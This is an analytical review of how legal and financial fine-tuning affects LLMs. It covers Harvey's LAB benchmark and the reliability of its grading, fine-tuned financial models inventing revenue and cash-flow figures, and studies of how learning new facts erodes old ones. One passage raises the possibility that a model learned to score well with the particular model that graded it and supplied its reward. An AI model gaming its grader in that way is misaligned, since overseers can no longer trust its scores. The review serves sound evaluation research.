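PRBench, from Scale AI, is a set of difficult professional questions in law and finance, with 250 in its hard subset. Harvey says that Tenet's gain of 0.8 points isn't statistically significant. Harvey presents the legal knowledge tests as evidence that a model can get better at long assignments without losing its grasp of the law. That seems fair, but the tests give little sign that Tenet knows more law than Kimi K3. There was little reason to expect it to, because the training supplied the documents for every task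 and rewarded the model for using them well. A lawyer has some grounds to expect better work from Tenet on a folder of contracts, but not on a hard legal question it has to answer from memory.

Harvey has also trained models for narrower jobs. One, a version of GLM-5.2, fills in tables from large sets of documents. In training, it learned to abstain when a question didn't apply to a document and to cite the exact supporting passage instead of padding its citations. It beat the strongest competing models by 12.1 points on citation quality but only 3.6 points on answer quality. The Chinese statute models also improved more on citations than on answers.

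In another project, Harvey and the company Engram trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to store a law firm's past work in its weights. The model met over 15% more criteria on searches for precedents. But it also had access to written notes on the same material, so the result doesn't show how much it had stored in its weights.

### Who wrote the test, and who marks it

In LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi cautions that LAB comes from a company that sells legal AI, and that its tasks reflect that company's choices about what good legal work looks like. He doesn't think this makes the benchmark unreliable. But it matters more once Harvey trains models on the same kind of task, because a model can learn Harvey's idea of a good memo, including its formatting, without becoming equally useful to other lawyers.

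Outside benchmarks partly address this. The best example is Redline Bench, from the company Crosby, because Harvey ran Tenet with Crosby's harness and grading setup and the score still rose by 6.2 points. APEX Agents is less independent because Mercor, which created it, also helped Harvey build its expert training data. Both benchmarks use a model to grade the work, so doubts about the grading remain.

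Applied Compute checked the marking before it trained GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same mark on over 95% of criteria, and where they did, the cheaper GPT-5 Mini matched them more than 97% of the time. These results are good evidence that the marking is consistent, but they don't show whether lawyers would agree with it, and the 97% figure excludes the criteria on which the two stronger models disagreed. GPT-5 Mini then marked the final test and apparently supplied the training reward as well, so GLM-5.1 may have learned to score well with that particular grader.

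Small marking errors also have a large effect on the all-pass rate. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, perfect work judged on 56 criteria would pass only 57% of the time. Errors like this would lower scores both before and after training, so they can't easily explain a rise, although a grading bias that the model learned to exploit could.

Vals AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis have both run LAB on a private set of 120 tasks. Vals AI found and fixed a bug that had hidden insertions and deletions in marked-up contracts from the judges, as its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) describes. Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. Under all-pass grading, one such criterion makes a whole task impossible, so they could have blocked up to 17 of the 120 tasks. These faults would have lowered Kimi K3's scores as well as Tenet's, but they show why outside runs are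 useful.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) used its own harness and a single Gemini judge. It found the same broad pattern as Harvey, with most models meeting a majority of criteria but completing very few tasks. Independent runs therefore support the benchmark's basic finding, but they don't confirm Harvey's training gains, because Tenet isn't among the 44 models that Vals AI lists or the top 15 in Artificial Analysis' table.

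The most useful addition came later, when Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to check each piece of work for hallucinations against the source documents. A material hallucination is one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and a single one now reduces the score for that task to zero. Three models from different companies do the marking. These results are from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*:

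| Model | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task | All criteria met, no material hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0 | 1.68 | 8.9 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5 | 0.62 | 13.1 |
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4 | 0.03 | 20.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8 | 0.06 | 15.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | 92.5 | 0.03 | 13.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0 | 0.75 | 7.2 |

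Meta's Muse Spark meets more criteria than any other model in the table, yet it averages more than one seriously misleading claim per task. GPT-6.2 Astra at the "High" setting meets slightly fewer criteria and makes about one such claim in 33 tasks. A high rubric pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how many false statements a model makes, so the higher pass rates of GLM-5.1 and Tenet don't show that they make fewer errors. Running this check on both models and their bases would be a much better test of that.

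According to Artificial Analysis, Harvey added the check because its studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. This complicates Harvey's remark about tone and style, because it suggests that lawyers notice at least some false claims when they compare answers, even if style matters more once the answers are equally correct.

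Astra for Law, which leads the table, is OpenAI's own legal product. The News International's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law* (2026) describes it as GPT-6 Astra combined with an index of US cases, statutes and regulations. In 2024 OpenAI had helped Harvey add case law to a model's weights because retrieval seemed too limited. Astra for Law lets the model look up the law instead, so its lead of almost six points over GPT-6.2 Astra isn't evidence for fine-tuning.

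## Invented figures in fine-tuned financial models

In finance, too, general models soon overtook the best-known specialist, BloombergGPT. The data company Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter model on 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as news and company filings, and 345 billion tokens of general text. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues report in *BloombergGPT* (2023) that it beat three open general models on most financial tasks. On Bloomberg's own sentiment tests, such as judging whether a story is good or bad news for a company, it averaged 62.5, while the next best model averaged 35.8.

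GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most of the tasks that Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On ConvFinQA, a set of calculations from financial reports, GPT-4 got 76.5% right and BloombergGPT 43.4%. GPT-4 also led on the sentiment of news and posts (88.1 to 75.1) and on headlines (86.0 to 82.2). BloombergGPT was ahead only at picking out names in financial agreements (60.8 to 56.7). Narrower training did better on headlines, where a small BERT model trained only to sort them scored 95.4, well above GPT-4.

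This history doesn't show what financial training does to a model. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, so there is no base model to compare it with. The tests also mostly require a label or a single number, and a model can do well on them but still make things up when it writes a paragraph about a company.

### A small model trained to write like an analyst

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested exactly that kind of writing, with matched models. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small general model, and used a low-memory form of LoRA to make two financial versions:

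- The prose model trained on about 1,000 examples of summaries, key points and risk factors in the style of financial reports.
- The arithmetic model trained on that kind of material plus about 500 questions and answers on financial concepts and about 2,000 calculations, such as ratios and growth rates.

All three models then summarised the same 240 inputs. Li and Liu created 160 synthetic inputs and took the other 80 from 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the regulator. Half of each group contained absolute figures, such as revenue in dollars. The rest could include percentages but no absolute figures.

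On an automatic quality scale from 1 to 5, training raised the prose model's score from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks. But its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, mainly because it invented revenue, cash flow and growth figures. Li and Liu still describe the bad summaries as fluent and polished. Each task had only ten samples, so the exact scores are imprecise.

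One 10-K excerpt reports that data center revenue rose 142% in a year but gives no amounts. The base model repeated the 142%. The prose model reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income, none of which is in the excerpt. The arithmetic model did mention the data center business, but reported its growth as 14% and its revenue as USD 1.1 billion. Both false versions look more like a finished financial summary than the accurate one because they contain the items an analyst would expect.

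### Three levels of invention

Li and Liu sort invented content by how hard it is to detect:

- Overt inventions are amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". A program can find these by looking for a currency sign or code next to a number.
- Covert-explicit inventions are quantities without a currency, such as "3.3 billion". The program has to extract each number and look for it in the input.
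- Covert-implicit inventions are claims about quantities that contain no number, such as "maintained stable debt levels". The program searches for typical phrases and checks whether the key word also appears in the input.

They also separate two abilities that are easy to confuse. Numerical competence is calculating correctly when asked. Numerical discipline is leaving out an absolute figure when the input gives no basis for one. It is a kind of abstention, except that the model still writes the summary and only withholds the number. Li and Liu measure it on the inputs that contain no absolute figures:

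$$\text{discipline} = 1 - \frac{\text{summaries with an invented currency amount}}{\text{all summaries of inputs without absolute figures}}$$

The table shows the share of summaries that the program flagged for overt invention.

| Inputs | Base (%) | Prose model (%) | Arithmetic model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no absolute figures (80) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Real filings, no absolute figures (40) | 2.5 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
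| Synthetic, with figures (80) | 0.0 | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| Real filings, with figures (40) | 35.0 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| All 240 | 5.4 | 82.5 | 90.8 |

The inputs without figures are the best evidence, because any amount in their summaries is unsupported and the program doesn't have to match amounts between the two. Two people who checked a sample of the summaries by hand agreed on every such case. The base model invented an amount in 1 of 120 summaries (0.8%), the prose model in 116 (96.7%) and the arithmetic model in 108 (90.0%). The prose and arithmetic models had lower rates on real filings than on synthetic text, but the rates were still very high, so the problem isn't limited to inputs that resemble the training data.

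The rows for inputs with figures are less reliable. The program flagged the base model on 14 of the 40 real filings, which Li and Liu attribute to amounts that the model copied correctly but reformatted, for example as "$X million". If all 14 were false alarms, the base model invented an amount in only one of its 240 summaries. The program could have wrongly flagged the tuned models too, but six of its seven false alarms in the hand-checked sample involved the base model, so the errors probably make the gap between the base and tuned models look smaller than it is.

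The two covert levels add little evidence. The program found covert-explicit inventions in 3.3% of the base model's summaries, 34.6% of the prose model's and 45.8% of the arithmetic model's, but it missed almost half of those the human checkers found. The base model had the highest rate of covert-implicit inventions, 17.9%, because the program mistook faithful paraphrases for inventions. The human checkers also agreed only moderately at that level.

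### The same amounts in unrelated summaries

The fine-tuned models inserted stock phrases and figures regardless of the input, which Li and Liu call template injection. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the prose model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the arithmetic model's. The base model never produced either figure.

The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the prose model's summaries and 80% of the arithmetic model's. These percentages overstate how often the models invented figures, because the phrase can introduce a correct amount. On the synthetic inputs with figures, all 80 of the prose model's summaries contained a stock pattern, but the program flagged an invented amount in only 47.

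The training loss helps explain the habit of inventing figures. If most example summaries include a sentence on operating cash flow, the model can lower its loss by always writing that sentence. The model learns the form of a summary, with a slot for each figure. This is a different problem from newly learned facts interfering with old ones.

Li and Liu describe the amounts themselves as memorised, but they don't trace them to particular training examples. The amounts could instead come from the way Mistral generates numbers. It writes them one digit at a time, and in these tests it always chose the most probable next token. If the input didn't indicate an amount, the model would tend to produce the same likely digits every time, which might be why so many of the amounts consist of ones, zeros and threes (1011, 1033, 1111).

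The difference matters for one of their recommendations, which is to filter out known stock figures. If the figures repeat partly because the model always picks the top token, then adding some randomness would make the amounts vary, and the filter would miss many figures that are just as false.

### Did the arithmetic training make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that training on numbers amplifies invention, because the overall rate rises from 82.5% to 90.8%. Their breakdown doesn't really support this. The whole increase comes from the 80 synthetic inputs with figures, where flagged summaries rose from 47 to 76. In every other group, the arithmetic model did the same as the prose model or slightly better. On inputs without figures, which Li and Liu use to define discipline, its rate of invention was lower, though that difference could be chance.

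The arithmetic model had also trained on 3.5 times as many examples. To check whether the amount of training was responsible, Li and Liu trained a control model on 3,500 examples of financial prose alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, 26.2 percentage points less than the arithmetic model, and they attribute that difference to the type of training data.

However, on synthetic inputs the control model got stuck repeating one sentence until it reached the length limit, so its summaries had few chances to invent anything. Li and Liu acknowledge that this makes 64.6% too low, but say that the 26.2-point difference is unaffected. That difference is 90.8 minus 64.6, so it must be affected too. The control still shows that more financial prose didn't fix the problem. It can't separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the questions on financial concepts, because the arithmetic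 model was trained on both.

The evidence on competence is also indirect. Li and Liu tested calculation on another model, trained only on arithmetic. It got 32% of 50 calculations right to within 1%, and the base model got none. They didn't give this test to the arithmetic model that wrote the summaries. It's plausible that one model became both better at arithmetic and more likely to invent figures, but they haven't shown both in the same model. They do clearly show that training on about 1,000 examples of financial prose was enough to end the base model's tendency to avoid inventing figures.

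### How far the result reaches

Mistral-7B is small and, as of late 2026, old. A larger model might be less likely to start inventing figures after fine-tuning, or it might invent amounts that fit the company better and are harder to spot. Li and Liu raise both possibilities but did not test them.

A bigger limitation is that the training data was synthetic and contained no examples showing the model when to withhold a number. A company that trains on real reports, including some where the input lacks figures and the summary leaves them out, might get a very different result. Li and Liu suggest adding such examples in future work. A few hundred of them could plausibly remove most of the problem, which would suggest that the cause was an easily fixed gap in the training data rather than financial fine-tuning as such.

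Some evidence from law suggests that specialist training need not make a model less cautious. After training on legal text, SaulLM-7B, also from the Mistral-7B family, was much more likely than its base model to answer "I don't know". However, its prompt invited that answer, while Li and Liu's models had to detect the missing figures without such a prompt.

The paper also reports some numbers carelessly. The abstract gives the arithmetic model's overt rate as 98%, but the results give 90.8%. The base model's total appears as both 5.4% and 5.8%, though the printed count of 15 out of 240 is 6.3%. An appendix compares some of the rates with earlier "original findings", so a few of these discrepancies are probably left over from a previous version. They are a reason not to rely on small differences, such as the one between the two tuned models, but they are too small to explain the gap between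 0.8% and 90% or more.

### Financial models that beat their own base

Papers on other financial models report solid gains over the models they started from. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-R1*, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the size of Li and Liu's model. They had the much larger DeepSeek-R1 write out its reasoning and answers to a large set of financial questions, and kept about 60,000 examples in which the answer was right and the reasoning passed a check by another model. They trained their model on these examples with SFT, then used RL that gave one point for a correct final answer and one for the required layout.

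| Test | Base (%) | Fin-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA, calculations from reports | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| ConvFinQA, the same in conversation | 66.0 | 85.0 |
| TFNS, sentiment of financial tweets | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Finance-Instruct-500K, general questions | 49.0 | 62.9 |
| Ant_Finance, Chinese exam-style questions | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Average | 65.6 | 75.2 |

The gains on the two calculation tests are too large to be luck. All five tests come from datasets that also supplied training questions, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with their style. But Fin-R1 also beat Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model more than four times its size, on both calculation tests. Fin-R1 probably got better at calculating answers from financial tables.

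The RL stage mattered. Liu and colleagues show an answer from the version that had only SFT, about a company that earns 4 yuan per share and whose shares cost 40 yuan. The model had learned from SFT how to lay out a careful calculation. It set out each step and divided 40 by 4 to get a price-to-earnings ratio of 10, but then concluded that the ratio was 100.

Newer models show smaller gains of the same kind. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) reports that ODA-Fin-RL-8B improved on Qwen3-8B by 3.1 points on average, most notably in numerical reasoning. *DianJin-R1* (2025) also used training on written-out reasoning, followed by RL. *QuantEval* (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter DianJin-R1 further. SFT improved its answers on both knowledge and reasoning, and RL then improved reasoning again but slightly lowered the knowledge score.

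An outside test had more mixed results. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, and asked models to find them. In one of these errors, the text gives growth as 10.9% but the table shows 5.7%. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found.

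Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 9.85%. Of the two financial models fine-tuned from it, DianJin-R1-7B scored higher, at 15.81%, and Fin-R1 scored lower, at 3.19%. Models had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error, so part of Fin-R1's drop could be a formatting problem like those of the medical models. The newer general model Qwen3-8B scored 39.99%, so here too a better base model raised the score far more than specialist training did.

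### Would these tests catch an invented figure?

Fin-R1's tests would catch some invented figures. In FinQA, the model gets a table and a question with one right answer. If it invents last year's revenue when calculating a growth rate, its answer will usually be wrong and lose the mark. But the score doesn't distinguish an invented figure from an arithmetic error, and the model can still get full marks if it includes a made-up cash flow figure alongside a correct answer.

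The calculation questions all have an answer in the material supplied, so a model never gains by withholding a number. Li and Liu's prose model could plausibly have improved on a test like FinQA and still have invented amounts in 97% of its summaries of texts without figures. The gains that Liu and colleagues report are therefore evidence of competence at calculation, but almost no evidence of whether a model avoids inventing figures. The accuracy reward used to train Fin-R1 also gives no credit for abstaining.

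Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer in *RealFin*. They took exam-style finance questions, removed a condition needed to answer each one, and replaced the correct option with "none of the above". On the English questions, Fin-R1 chose "none of the above" 84.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the general model GPT-5.1-mini. Two older financial models, DISC-FinLLM and FinGPT, chose it 12.3% and 3.5% of the time.

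"None of the above" was always the right choice in this test, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Dai and colleagues therefore checked whether the model's explanation also named the missing condition. Fin-R1's explanations did so in 42.5% of cases, the highest rate among the eight models they checked this way. The rate was 29.2% for DianJin-R1-32B and only 8.4% for XuanYuan3-70B, another financial model, even though XuanYuan3-70B chose the right option as often as Fin-R1.

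This is a good sign for Fin-R1, and it suggests that financial training doesn't always stop a model from holding back an unsupported answer. Dai and colleagues credit a design in which the model checks the conditions before choosing an answer, although neither of the two rewards in Fin-R1's training is given for doing so. They also didn't test the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the habit might come from there. And picking an option that says no answer fits is much easier than leaving a gap in a summary, where the prompt doesn't list that option.

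*FAITH* (2025) describes a benchmark, built from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, that measures whether a model's figures agree with the tables it was given. This should catch misreported figures, but catching invented figures like those from Li and Liu's models also requires inputs that lack the figures. Nobody has yet reported testing Fin-R1 and its base model on summaries with missing figures, which would take only the 120 inputs that Li and Liu already have.

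## What happens when fine-tuning teaches new facts

Companies often fine-tune a model to teach it facts it lacks, such as details of new drugs, recent rulings or their own products. But learning new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones, even if every new fact is true. The invented amounts in Li and Liu's financial summaries probably had a different cause.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

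Most later work builds on an experiment from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues. They took short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata, and checked whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of solved examples. For each set, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

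- Highly known: the most probable answer is always right.
- Maybe known: the most probable answer is sometimes right.
- Weakly known: the most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of facts it didn't already know, and tested it on other questions. The model learned these unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown facts had caused almost no loss of accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the facts, and accuracy had fallen most with the training sets that had the highest share of unknown facts.

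A linear formula fits these results well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The formula predicts that a model that has learned a training set of only unknown facts will score 15.6 points lower than one that has learned a training set of only known facts. The effect also appeared on types of questions that weren't in the training set, but it was less than half as large.

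The model even got worse at questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on facts that were new to it, it correctly answered 95.6% of the "highly known" test questions at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% once it had learned all of them.

They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training facts were known and half unknown, this raised the accuracy of attempted answers from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model attempted only 58.7% of the questions. Across all questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% and wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%. Like SaulLM-7B, the model made fewer errors mostly by abstaining.

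### Old answers lost as new ones go in

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured the loss of old facts more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts kept out of training. They defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model had previously answered correctly.

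Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes, as the model learned the answer format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model only on known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%. The new facts therefore caused the fall, not fine-tuning itself.

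Larger models lost a little less. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 85 to 86% accuracy, 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts. Losses were larger for less firmly known facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43%. A general model's specialist knowledge is probably often less firm too, so the average loss on well-known facts may understate the risk in medicine or law.

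### Three explanations and a test with invented places

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Readiness to answer: every training example rewards an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the fact.
- Limited capacity: the model has room for only so many facts, and new ones push out old ones.
- Interference: learning a fact about one thing changes weights that also produce answers about similar things.

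In one experiment, researchers taught a model which countries invented places were in, using between 1,000 and a million places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. But learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning places with random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points, however many there were.

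Limited capacity can't easily explain the difference in damage, because a million identifiers should take up as much room as a million names. If the damage came from the model becoming readier to answer, names and identifiers should cause similar damage, since both train it to answer questions about places it has never seen. If it came from interference, the names should cause more damage, because "Bergadena" resembles real place names and the identifiers don't.

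Kaplan and colleagues then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar each kind was to real city names inside the base model, before any fine-tuning. The losses after training on 10,000 places follow the same order:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Loss on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
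| Made only of pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |

They explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a vector $k$ for each subject to a vector $u$ for each answer. A training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by about

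$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j,\; k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the similarity between the two subjects. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. If it overtakes the score of "Italy", the model gets Milan wrong. Training on an identifier instead of a name pushes just as strongly towards Greece, but the identifier's vector has so little in common with Milan's that the scores for Milan barely change. This explanation predicts which names will do more damage, but not how much damage they will do.

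This is strong evidence for interference, but weaker evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning makes a model readier to guess. Identifiers are easy to distinguish from place names, so a model could learn to guess only when an identifier appears. The test also counts only lost answers to questions the model could answer before, so it would not detect more guessing on questions the model could never answer. The two explanations could therefore both be true.

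### Two ways to limit the loss

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies, with these results for the 16,000 facts in the main experiment:

| Training | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8 |

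Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns almost none of the new ones. It still learns the answer format, so this could suit a developer who wants to change how a model responds rather than add knowledge. The result fits Tanwar and colleagues' view that medical fine-tuning writes new knowledge into the feed-forward layers. An appendix states that training the whole attention block isn't enough to prevent the loss of old facts, but the paper's own figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model contradict this.

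Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts but penalises changes in its outputs. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the answer format. They keep a frozen copy of it as a "teacher", then train the model on all the facts with a two-part loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_j/\tau)\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\big)\right]$$

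- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, which teaches the new facts.
- $z_j$ is the list of raw scores that the model gives to all possible tokens at position $j$, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.
- KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's. It is zero if they are the same.
- The sum divided by $|M|$ averages this over the token positions in an example, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the examples in a batch.
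- $\tau$ is a temperature. The chosen value of 0.5 gives more weight to the most probable tokens, and the factor $\tau^2$ offsets the effect of the temperature on the strength of the penalty.
- $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. A higher value protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones. Kaplan and colleagues used 1.

With this penalty, accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Methods that restrict the weights instead of the outputs were much less effective. The best of these was LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and its accuracy ended at 83.4%. Many specialised models use LoRA, but that doesn't guarantee that they keep what the base model knew.

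Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers written by a stronger model. A judging model rated the base model's answers above a fixed set of reference answers 38.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's answers above them 50.5% of the time. Accuracy on a set of held-out facts fell from 82.0% before training to 79.5% at the end. That loss is small, though, and the two results come from different points in training. With self-distillation, the model's answers were rated above the reference answers 52.3% of the time and accuracy rose to 85.2%, so fine-tuning can make answers more appealing without making recall of facts worse.

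### When every fact of one kind is new

Gekhman and colleagues saw the worst damage after 50 passes through the data, far more than most developers use. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found large losses after only three passes. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000, and tested it on the other half.

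They then repeated the fine-tuning with people the model had never seen, using only one kind of question at a time. Accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half in all four cases. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three kinds fell by at most about 3 points. An experiment with real facts from EntityQuestions showed a similar pattern.

Dang and colleagues found that the damage was much smaller when the training data included some known facts of the same kind. Without them, even a small number of new facts did serious harm. A training set about a new product line, in which every price and feature is new to the model, could therefore be riskier than a larger set that mixes known and new facts.

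The damage was also greater for questions with similar wording than for questions with the same meaning. Dang and colleagues trained some models on reasoning questions about unknown people and others on the same questions about known people. The models trained on unknown people did 16.6% worse on questions with similar wording but a different meaning (such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd), and only 6.7% worse on questions with the same meaning in different words. This fits the finding about similar names, where the new facts also did most harm to questions that looked like them.

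As accuracy fell, the attention layers also gave less weight to the tokens of the person's name when the models produced the answer. Holding these layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the drop in accuracy, which suggests that the lower weight on the name is part of the cause.

Dang and colleagues also found a simple remedy in putting known facts at the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples worked less well. The remedy helped even with kinds of fact that weren't in the final batch, so it does more than reinforce particular facts.

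### Long answers about half-learned material

Fine-tuning can also fail to teach the new facts, as Porwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but those questions closely resembled the ones it was trained on.

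They tested what the model had learned about 39 of the library's functions in stages, and only functions that passed one stage went on to the next. The model could describe 20 of the 23 functions whose names make their purpose clear, such as "add_data", but only three of the 16 with less descriptive names. When asked which function does a given job, it named the right one for 9 of the 20 and none of the three.

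The study reports the last result as 0% retrieval, but that figure rests on only three functions, so the failure to describe 13 of the 16 is better evidence. The model also seems to have guessed from the names of the other functions, because it picked the right one from a list of similar names in only one of nine cases.

The fine-tuned Llama 2's answers to the test questions averaged 86.1 words and 2.36 specialist terms, compared with 47.6 words and 1.58 terms in the reference answers. They therefore had fewer specialist terms per 100 words (2.7 against 3.3). Porwal and colleagues didn't compare the model with the untuned Llama 2, which may have been just as wordy, so the study doesn't show that fine-tuning made the answers longer. It does show that a model can write at length about material it has barely learned. GPT-4 marked the answers against the references, but nobody checked whether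 the extra details in 38% of the answers were true.

### From isolated facts to continued pretraining

Most of these experiments repeat isolated facts in a few fixed sentences. Continued pretraining for a model like SaulLM uses hundreds of billions of tokens, in which the same fact can appear in many contexts. Developers also often mix in general text, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that stored facts are fragile when continued pretraining includes no old data.

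Dang and colleagues ran a small test of continued pretraining. When all the birth-year facts in the training text were new, accuracy on known birth years fell from 65.5% to 56.0%. With ten times as much data, it fell from 81.7% to 13.0%. They think the number of weight updates explains the difference, which would be alarming for a full-scale run. But the training text was all questions and answers strung together, with no general text, so these results are close to a worst case.

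Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small general model, OLMo 2 1B, on documents, which is closer to real practice. Some runs taught it facts about invented people, and others taught it which companies make certain real products. In both cases, it began to fail on facts it had known before this training. With invented people, its recall of those facts recovered as training went on, even though none of them appeared in the documents, and later declined slowly. With real products, its recall never recovered.

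Most of the old facts were still in the model, and they came back when Palit and colleagues removed from each weight update the single direction that accounted for most of the change. Their explanation is that, early in training, all the new facts push the model's internal states towards the new answers, which hides the old ones. When the new facts are about invented people, this shared push doesn't help the model choose among the new answers, so later training reverses it. The push remains when the facts are about products, because there it does help the model choose, since a car's name suggests a carmaker.

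Medical facts are probably more like the products, since a drug's name often hints at its class. Developers can restore a hidden fact more easily than an erased one, but a patient who asks about it gets a wrong answer either way.

SaulLM-54B's gain of about eight points from legal pretraining shows that the benefits can outweigh any such losses. For the medical models trained on PubMed papers, gains and losses may have roughly cancelled out, but Jeong and colleagues' win and loss rates measure only the net effect. Interference is well established for fine-tuning on batches of new facts, but its size in large-scale continued pretraining is unknown.

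### Training aimed at factuality

If new facts cause the trouble, a developer could train the model only on claims it already knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stick to What You Know*, using real conversations instead of isolated facts. They split the training answers into single claims and quizzed the base model, Qwen3-4B, on each one. They then varied the share of factual claims that the model already knew, and kept the number of training examples with a refusal fixed at 302. Afterwards, they asked each version for biographies of 500 people:

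| Known claims in training (%) | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 |
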